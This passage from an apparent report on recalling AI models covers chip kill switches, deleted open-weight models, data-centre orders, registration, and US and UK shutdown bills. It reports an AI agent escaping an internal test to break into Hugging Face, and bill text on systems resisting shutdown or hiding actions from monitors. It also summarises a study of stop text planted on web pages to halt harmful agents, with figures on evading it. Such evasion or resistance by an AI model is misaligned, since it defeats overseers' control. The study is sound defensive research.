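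A government could also use the switch for its own ends. The US government needed Anthropic's staff to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026. If chips needed periodic licences, a government in a trade dispute could stop a foreign hospital's computers simply by not renewing their licences, even if they had never run a dangerous model. A treaty that divided the keys among several states would reduce this risk, but those states would first have to agree on which models to stop.

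### What Congress has chosen so far

American lawmakers have considered a switch of this kind, mainly to keep advanced chips out of China, but have so far settled for tracking. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, planned a bill on both, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. It would have required regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence.

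The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, required only location verification at first. But it also told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and let it require such methods later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to include slowing chips down or installing a kill switch.

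A draft from July 2025 closed most of that opening. Under one clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Act may not be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause limits only what the Act itself can require, so a manufacturer could still install a kill switch, and a later law could demand one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore slightly overstates the clause in *The Chip Security Act* when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action's summary of the 2026 House version describes a similar protection for the chips' functionality.

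The simplest technical way to verify a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the private key to a computer nearer the server. The July draft also accepted regular on-site inspections, so an exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip.

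The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

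On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a data centre has and where they are. More than 100,000 graphics processors already use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Like a launcher that warns users about a withdrawn model, it helps honest customers, who can use it to prove that their chips are where they should be.

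Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century. The Act would require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae notes that it would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place.

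Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each one verify its licence before connecting. This revives the part of his 2025 plan that Congress left out, and it is close to the scheme Sastry and colleagues discuss. It could make smuggled chips useless, but a licensed chip would still run a withdrawn open-weight model unless the licence also set conditions on software and the chip could check them.

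## Withdrawing a model through repositories, data centres and users

If copies of a model have no working kill switch, anyone who wants to recall it has to rely on others. Repositories such as Hugging Face can delete the files, cloud companies can stop running them, and a court or regulator can order users to stop using the model. None of them can delete a file from a user's own computer, but together they control how most people find and use a model.

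### What happened when developers deleted their models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that within about a week of the first applications, somebody had posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent of the weights, which let people download them from one another without a central server. By 4 March one user had downloaded the weights and was running the smallest version. Vice reported that Meta seemed to be sending takedown requests to control the spread.

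One of these requests went to GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 20 March. Meta (2023) alleged that all or most of the copies of one repository infringed its rights to the same extent as the original, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. The request came at least 16 days after the leak, and deleting pages on GitHub could not stop people who already had the files from sharing them by torrent.

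Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model its researchers released in April 2024. They deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output, according to their statement, which Android Authority reproduced. 404 Media found that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that the project's own chat channel appeared to contain a link to a list of copies.

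Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices, on 25 August 2025. It removed the code for generating speech 11 days later, on 5 September, after discovering that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), still links to the weights of a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Volunteers had backed up the project before Microsoft removed the code, so people could still get the code too.

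In 2026, Microsoft removed Lens, its model for making images from text, from Hugging Face. The people who copied it could point to no public explanation, and it is unclear how long the files had been available. SceneWorks' *Lens (base)*, a copy still on Hugging Face, offers weights that SceneWorks describes as byte-for-byte identical to the original, after comparing them with another company's copy. Someone else unconnected to Microsoft has reposted the unmodified model with the developers' own description, *Lens* by Guo, Luo and colleagues. An unsigned blog post, 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, describes the same pattern for a second family of Microsoft image models, but nobody seems to have confirmed it.

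In each of the confirmed cases, outsiders kept copies, whether the developer took hours or weeks to act. The sample is biased, though, because journalists write about a deleted model when copies turn up, but not when nobody copied it. Deletion probably works fairly well for obscure models, but a model dangerous enough to recall is unlikely to stay obscure for long.

### What a repository can remove

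Meta could use copyright law against the LLaMA copies because it had never allowed people to pass the weights on. A developer that releases a model openly gives up this option. Microsoft published Lens under the MIT licence, which permits anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the second uploader cites that licence as permission. Microsoft would have trouble arguing that such a copy infringes its rights. A developer could write a licence that ends when it withdraws the model, but that would conflict with the definition of open source, and only people who respect licences would comply.

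A repository can also delete models under its own rules, without waiting for a copyright claim. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing. In one case a co-founder removed the model himself, citing the company's rule against impersonation without consent. Hugging Face left up similar models of Joe Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Applying a rule evenly is difficult when people upload new models all the time.

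Exact copies are the easiest to find. Hugging Face could find SceneWorks's copy, and block the next one, with the same comparison that SceneWorks used to show its copy was authentic. Fine-tuned and compressed versions are harder to find, for the same reasons that the launcher's list of hashes failed. But many uploaders name the model they started from because they want people to find their work, and a repository could use these labels to remove a large share of a model's derivatives in a day. After a few such removals, uploaders who disagreed with them would stop naming the original model.

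Some releases don't depend on a repository. In September 2023 Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a torrent link on Twitter. Mistral could delete the post but not the copies on the computers of people who had downloaded the model, which is why 404 Media headlined its article *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*.

### The memory a trillion weights need

Data centres matter for a recall only if people need them to run the model. For a very large model they mostly do, because an inference program has to keep the weights in memory that the processor can read quickly. The weights need about as much memory as disk space, so Mistral Large 4 needs the amounts below. The consumer card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the server chip is Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes.

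| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Consumer cards needed | Server chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 66 | 15 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 33 | 8 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 17 | 4 |
| 1 | 131 GB | 5 | 1 |

A rented server usually has eight of these chips, or 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit version fits with plenty of room, the 8-bit version barely fits, and the 16-bit version needs two servers. These are minimum requirements, because the program also needs memory for the conversation and intermediate results. The LLaMA user of March 2023, for example, needed about 22 gigabytes to run a model whose 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits.

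Someone with a home computer can still run Large 4, but slowly. The 52 billion weights it uses for each token take up 26 gigabytes at 4 bits. If the computer reads them from a solid-state drive at 7 gigabytes a second, each token takes about 3.7 seconds and a 500-token answer takes about half an hour. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten this. These speeds are too slow for a chatbot or for an attack that needs thousands of attempts, but may be good enough for someone who wants one answer.

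Even compressed to 1 bit per weight, which usually makes a model less accurate, Large 4 wouldn't fit on an ordinary laptop. Starting from a smaller model helps far more than compression. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) collects notable releases of June and July 2026 from Hugging Face. They include a model with 952 billion parameters, which needs a server much like the one for Large 4, and a 1-bit model with 27 billion parameters, which runs on a laptop and takes up 3.9 gigabytes instead of the 54 it would need at 16 bits. A recall through data centres would hardly affect the people who run the smaller model.

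### How far an order to data centres reaches

The easiest service for a developer to close is its own. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, after Gemma made a false claim about the U.S. senator Marsha Blackburn. Programmers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google considered the removal sufficient, but Senator Blackburn (2025) disagreed in a letter to the company, pointing out that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. (The figure may count downloads rather than people, including repeat downloads.) Removing Gemma from AI Studio stopped casual visitors from using it there but had no effect on the downloaded copies.

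Other companies may also be running the model, and they don't need a contract with the developer. OctoAI, a cloud company, quickly started offering WizardLM-2, and Microsoft withdrew the model almost immediately afterwards. In a post from the same week, OctoAI still invited readers to try it. OctoAI called the service "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep replacing the model behind it with better ones. The company was open about what it was running, but a regulator searching its catalogue for the withdrawn name would have missed it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it could ask AWS, its partner, to cut off access, but Microsoft had no such partnership with OctoAI and depended on its voluntary cooperation.

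A government can compel a hosting company to stop running a model if the company falls under its law. Public model services advertise for customers, so they are easy to find, and stopping one cuts off all its users at once. A customer who rents a bare server and loads the weights privately is harder to notice. The cloud company normally sees the bill and the traffic, but not which model is in memory. If the customer also rents a trusted execution environment, the company cannot inspect the memory, because the environment is designed to prevent it.

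Governments have begun to make data centres check their customers, though for another purpose. A U.S. Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Suppliers also need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

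That limit suits a rule about training large models. But running Large 4 takes only eight chips, so 330 would be enough for 41 separate copies. A rule meant to catch a single copy of a withdrawn model would have to cover rentals of one server, which are so common that checking every customer would be a very large job. An amendment proposed in the UK also relies on data centres, and the same difference between a large training run and a single server would matter there.

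If all the major cloud companies obeyed an order to withdraw a model the size of Large 4, most of its use would probably end within days, because few people own suitable hardware. The order would not stop companies and universities with their own servers, hosts in countries that ignore it, or people willing to run the model slowly on a home computer. For a model that fits on one consumer graphics card, the order would close the commercial services but affect no one else. This is a guess based on hardware, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such an order against an open model.

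### Telling users to stop

On 19 October 2026 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models are open-weight. The agencies must also remove other companies' services that use its model, and may not buy new ones. The department was worried that sensitive data could end up in China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory.

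An order like this can work because the government is addressing its own offices. It knows which agencies exist, can inspect their computers and pays their suppliers. The hardest part will be finding the model in other companies' products. A supplier that built its software on DeepSeek's weights may not mention it, and one that bought a component from another company may not know the weights are there. The concern about data also applies more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to a copy of the weights on an agency's own server, which sends nothing to China unless the software around it does.

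Extending the order to everyone would be much harder. Uko (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that the administration was reportedly considering a wider ban on Chinese models in July, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but that the downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. A court order has a similar weakness because it binds only the people it names, and Irdeto had to ask a court to help identify even one game cracker.

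### Registration as an off switch

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, thinks people underestimate what law can do here because they picture a government making a rule and then sending the police. In a late 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*, she described a register that would serve as an off switch. She wanted to know how a society could turn off the market for a machine, whereas technical researchers had been asking whether the machine would resist being turned off.

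Hadfield developed the proposal with Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Each country would set up an office to register powerful models, starting at about the level of GPT-4. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, computing power, known abilities, safety test results and safeguards. A new law would make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model, or services based on one. Hadfield explicitly includes open-source models.

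The office can refuse to register a model, and its off switch is to remove a model from the register if somebody discovers a serious fault. Other organisations would have to check the register before doing business, just as banks must check who their customers are and employers must check a foreign worker's visa. These organisations have lawyers who want to avoid a penalty, so the government wouldn't need to find every violation itself. Hadfield calls this distributed enforcement and considers it sturdier than enforcement by a single agency.

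Removal from the register could have a large effect on law-abiding users. Cloud companies would stop offering the model, repositories would take it down because giving it away would be illegal, and software companies would have to replace it in their products. A bank might refuse to finance a business that depended on it. The register would also solve a problem with the warning list described earlier, because someone would have the job of keeping the list and the legal authority to decide what goes on it.

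The rule covers selling, buying and giving away a model, but not running a copy one already has. A hospital that downloaded a model while it was registered could keep using it, so a full recall would also need a ban on use. There are so many derivatives that requiring a separate entry for each would overwhelm a small office, while treating them all as part of the original would mean removing harmless versions along with the faulty one. Hadfield says only that the scheme would probably need some rule for products built on a registered model.

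Her main aim was to influence investment. Companies spend billions on large models because they expect to sell access to them, so losing the market would make an unsafe model a bad investment. This works best on hosted models, but it also puts pressure on a company like Mistral, which gives away weights but earns money from services. It has less effect on a developer that doesn't need the income, or one whose government pays for development.

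An audience member asked whether any of this could stop China. Hadfield answered that countries could require registration from foreign companies that want to sell in their markets, as they already do with product standards. She conceded that people would cheat and that black markets would exist, but said that governments currently have no crime to investigate, and an illegal model would at least give police and prosecutors something to act on.

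### Stopping an agent that is already running

All the measures so far try to take a model out of use. The owner of a website under attack by an AI agent has a more urgent problem and may not know which model it is. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) used a test they call KILLBENCH to examine whether a website's owner could stop such an agent by putting text on a page for it to read.

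In a later revision of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested agents on seven practice websites with 550 harmful requests, such as to collect personal data, harass people or look for security holes. The agents ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, and the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Some agents saw only text and some also saw images. Others were told to ignore anything on a page that told them to stop. Another agent ran on a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. The stop text was always on the second page the agent visited.

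Some agents refuse a harmful request before they read any stop text. GPT-5.2 carried out only 37.8 per cent of the requests to the end when there was none, while Gemma 4 carried out 99.5 per cent. To measure the effect of the text alone, Lee and colleagues left out the early refusals:

rate = (runs that stop at the text) / (all runs − runs the agent refused earlier).

If an agent immediately refuses 20 of 100 requests and stops at the text in another 40, the rate is 40 of the remaining 80, or 50 per cent. The study compared four kinds of text and gave 250 harmless tasks to an agent running GPT-5.2 to measure how often the same text stopped legitimate work.

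| Text on the page | Harmful runs stopped, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| A command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A computer-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. The text found by automated search did best with an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could see images, stopping 98 per cent of its runs. Across all texts and types of agent, the rate was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma 4. The model without safety training almost never stopped for the legal warning, but it stopped in more than a third of runs with either of the two most effective texts. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training that removed its refusals taught it to obey harmful users but did not change its tendency to follow instructions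 that appear in its surroundings.

False alarms are the bigger problem for a website owner. A command to stop halted nearly every harmless agent, so a shop using it would turn away customers' shopping assistants along with attackers. The searched text did better because it is designed to make the model treat its task as illegitimate, which is more often true of a harmful task. It still stopped GPT-5.2 from completing 72 per cent of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have finished. Lee and colleagues suggest putting such texts only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments.

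Real attackers would probably evade shutdown more often than the agents in the test did. Every test agent that got far enough saw the text, but a real one might never open the page, or its operator might use a filter to remove the text before the model reads it. If only half of the agents saw the searched text, the average share it stopped would fall from 47 to about 24 per cent. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also tell it to ignore such messages, which in the test cut the average to 16 per cent for the searched text and 8 per cent for the command. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and they recorded whether agents stopped, not whether they had caused harm.

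Better agent security may weaken the method further. The stop text relies on agents following instructions they find on web pages. Criminals hijack other people's agents in the same way, so developers are trying to train their models to ignore such instructions. If they succeed, agents will ignore the stop text too, unless websites and developers agree on a signed signal that agents can recognise. Even then, an agent running on somebody's own copy of the weights would not have to honour the signal.

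A stop text also ends only one run. The attacker can restart the same copy a minute later, perhaps against a different website, and every other copy is unaffected. A recall would have to prevent the next run too. But a website owner can use a stop text without the developer's help, the attacker's name or a list of copies, and an interruption of a few minutes may give the owner enough time to block an account or take a payment page offline.

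## What laws and bills require of weights the developer no longer holds

A law requiring a kill switch must specify which company has to maintain the switch and which copies of the model the switch has to stop. Drafters in California, Washington, London and Brussels have specified these differently, and the differences matter most once a developer has published the weights.

### How California narrowed "full shutdown"

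Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the first version, this meant stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, this definition required the developer to be able to stop copies on the computers of anyone who had downloaded the model, including people it did not know.

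Open-source developers objected that nobody could comply with the shutdown duty, so it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any model the bill covered. Their objection had some basis in the bill's wording. An amended version that spring limited the shutdown to computers held by the original developer or by someone who operates a computing cluster, a large group of connected machines. This excluded a copy on a student's laptop but still covered a stranger's copy in a big commercial data centre, which the developer couldn't stop without the operator's help.

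In June the definition of a full shutdown changed again, to mean stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer had to be able to stop the copies it controlled, such as those on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's machine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047* (2024), assured the open-source community that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This is a correct reading of the amended clause.

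Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough would have become the developer of a new covered model and needed a shutdown capability for it. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and the threshold for fine-tuning one of these would have been at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning costs about $30 million. Hardly anyone who downloads a model spends that much on changing it, so for nearly all derivatives in other people's hands, nobody would have been required to have a shutdown capability.

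The bill gave operators of computing clusters a separate shutdown duty, but only for training. They had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to switch off the machines doing the training. The bill covered clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, which gives the operator time to notice. The duty would not have applied to a customer who rented eight chips to run a finished model.

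### What California still asked before release

Open models remained subject to the pre-release duties. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol, name the tests it would run and put senior staff in charge of compliance. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to put reasonable safeguards in place. From 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, either as a hosted service or as a download.

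The release clauses, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, do not contain the words "controlled by a developer". They required the developer to take reasonable steps to stop its model's derivatives from causing critical harm, including derivatives made by strangers. The bill's definition of derivatives covered copies with their safeguards removed and copies fine-tuned below the $30 million line. Trained refusals are so easy to remove that a developer about to publish weights could hardly have relied on them as its safeguard. A developer that kept its model hosted could have pointed to its filters, monitoring and ability to close accounts as safeguards.

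The same duty was therefore harder to meet for developers who released weights openly, although the bill set no separate standard for them. This is probably why many open-source developers kept opposing SB 1047 after the June amendment. The committee considered the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models above the $100 million threshold and forbade release only in extreme cases. How hard the duty was to meet would have depended largely on what a court or an auditor accepted as reasonable for a model that anyone can alter.

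Some duties continued after release. The developer had to certify its compliance every year for as long as the model remained available for public use. A company can end this duty for a hosted model by closing the service, but the developer of a published model might have had to certify it indefinitely, because nobody can make such a model unavailable everywhere. The developer also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Theft, escape or accidental release of the weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but the list of incidents did not include deliberate publication.

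The Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of the model and its weights, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Such an order would have erased an open-model developer's own copy but left downloaded copies in use. The fines might have worried a developer more. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

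The legislature passed a revised version of the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

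### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as placing a duty on "developers of the most powerful AI systems". The bill itself places the duty on companies that operate such a system and offer it to others, whether or not they developed it. A hosted model's developer is usually also its operator, so the difference matters mainly for published models.

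The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the system. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability, or switching services that depend on a model to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". O'Brien, Ee and Williams had proposed nearly the same steps for hosted models in 2023.

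After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to use any of these powers. The company would have to preserve the weights, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Government inspectors would then verify this. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

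Covered incidents include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. They also include conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. It is unclear how far this covers misuse. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy and it does what he wants, the operator intended the result but the developer did not, and a court could read "or" to mean either that one party's lack of intent is enough or that both must lack it.

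### Who would need a switch

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must keep a switch for such a system only if it operates the system or something that incorporates it, offers the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

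Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, sells access to it and also publishes the weights. The same model then runs in many places, with these invented revenues:

| Who runs the model | Offers it to others | Revenue from it last year | Must keep a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a hosted service | Yes | $800 million | Yes |
| A cloud company, from the published weights | Yes | $600 million | Yes |
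| A start-up, from the published weights | Yes | $5 million | No |
| A hospital, on its own servers | No | None | No |

The cloud company needs a switch even though it had no part in making the model. This is sensible, because the company can stop its own service without the developer's help. But if a hundred start-ups host the same weights and earn $5 million each, none of them needs a switch, even though together they also take in $500 million. The bill separately exempts anyone who runs or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

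The revenue test could exempt new models at first. A model that goes on sale in June has earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so if "such technology" means that particular model, its operator needs no switch until the following January at the earliest. On this reading, Anthropic would not have needed one for Fable 5 when the government forced the model's suspension. The drafters can hardly have wanted to exempt a model's first months, when people know least about it. The Secretary could probably treat successive models as one technology, but a clearer definition would be safer.

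A developer that publishes weights and runs no service for others seems to fall outside the bill. A download page might count as an "other similar mechanism", but that would be a stretch. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it, and a download, unlike the listed examples, hands over the system itself. A company could therefore escape the shutdown duty by closing its hosted service and leaving the weights online, which would make its model harder to stop. The bill creates an incentive to do this, though few companies would give up $500 million a year to escape the duty.

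### A company that hosts a model and publishes it

The bill is harder to apply to the developer in the first row of the table, which earns enough from its hosted service to be covered and whose model people have also downloaded. This developer must be able to "stop inference of a covered technology of such covered entity", but the bill does not settle whether that technology includes the downloaded copies.

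If the words cover only the system the company operates, it can comply by switching off its own servers. This reading fits the rest of the text better. The listed steps, such as slowing inference or suspending an account, work only if requests pass through the company's machines. The duty to preserve telemetry, the operating data a system sends back to its provider, also fits this reading, because an ordinary downloaded copy sends none. The company could then obey an order and truthfully confirm that it had shut down its service, while the start-up and the hospital kept running their copies.

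If the words cover the model wherever it runs, the company cannot comply. The duty to notify users applies only "to the extent practicable", but the duty to maintain a shutdown capability has no such qualification. A continuing violation at the maximum rate of $2 million a day would cost $730 million a year. The bill excuses small or technical violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but a company cannot recall published weights to correct this one. A cautious lawyer would advise against publishing weights until the Secretary had ruled out this reading, even if it seemed unlikely.

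The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and then every year, and to consider how a technology's weights "are made available". It does not specify whether this should favor including or excluding a technology. A Secretary could exempt downloaded copies because the developer no longer controls them, or extend the definition to companies that only publish weights because nobody can recall those models. That extension would create a duty that a publisher could meet only by not publishing, which is the result California removed from its own bill.

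The timetable makes this uncertainty worse. The first update of the definitions and the first binding shutdown rules have the same 90-day deadline, so a company might learn on the same day that it was covered and what it had to do. Voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would follow within 180 days, which could be three months after the binding rules.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (26 November 2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee and had not had a floor vote. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended on 3 January. Otherwise, he will have to introduce it again.

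Broadband Breakfast connects the bill with a break-in at Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, but the text carries a printing date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so drafting had already begun. The bill might not have covered the break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the agent used a model that OpenAI had not released. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agent was taking part in an internal test. The text also leaves open whether that exclusion still holds after an agent has left the test and attacked a real company.

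### Britain's power over data centres

In the spring of 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed dealing with the problem at the data centres where models run. His proposal would add to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British security rules for essential services and their suppliers. The text is in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). By early June, eleven other MPs had signed it, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. The trade press called the powers a "kill switch", as in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

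The clause would have let ministers make regulations empowering the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system had contributed to a security or operational failure, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The clause included contributions made "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it covered human misuse more clearly than the American bill does.

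Operators of data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the Secretary of State and practise regularly. After a shutdown they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. The Secretary of State would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

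For open weights, this design has an advantage over both American bills because it doesn't depend on the developer. If a British company took Mistral Large 4 from Hugging Face and offered it to two million people from a data centre in Slough, the Secretary of State could order the data centre's operator to stop running the model. Mistral would not have to act or even know about the order. The operator could also rehearse the shutdown, which comes close to the demonstration that Russell wanted from developers.

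But the clause would probably have failed against a private copy. It defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of individuals in the UK, or to providers of essential services. A criminal who rents one server, loads the weights and attacks a water company has not made the system available to anyone. On the most natural reading, this would not be an emergency of the kind the clause described, so the Secretary of State could not have used the power even to close the data centre housing the server. A copy in another country would have been out of reach in any case.

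If the definition were wider, closing a data centre would stop the private copy, but also everything else in the building. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that a general shutdown could do more damage than the incident, because large organisations run thousands of models and connected services. He would prefer that they know which passwords and network connections each agent can use, and be able to revoke those alone. Although his company sells software to such organisations, the advice is sound for a business dealing with its own agents, but it does not help a water company under attack from a server it cannot access.

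MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June together with many other proposals, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Several speakers mentioned kill switches as a threat. One recalled that Norway and Denmark had found switches in hundreds of buses imported from China that could have disabled their public transport. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the American decision to withdraw Fable 5 from foreign nationals as an example of Britain's dependence on decisions made elsewhere. A country that rents most of its AI from abroad has reason to fear that someone outside the country could shut it off.

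The bill evidently reached the House of Lords without the clause, because peers tried again there. In September the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a shutdown power as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He argued that the government had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

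The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). This is a good reason not to expect a British order to recall a model, but a weaker reason to refuse the power in Sobel's clause, which was meant to stop a system that was doing damage from a data centre within reach of British law. Copies abroad would matter for that purpose only if the attacker could quickly move to one of them, as an attacker with open weights often could.

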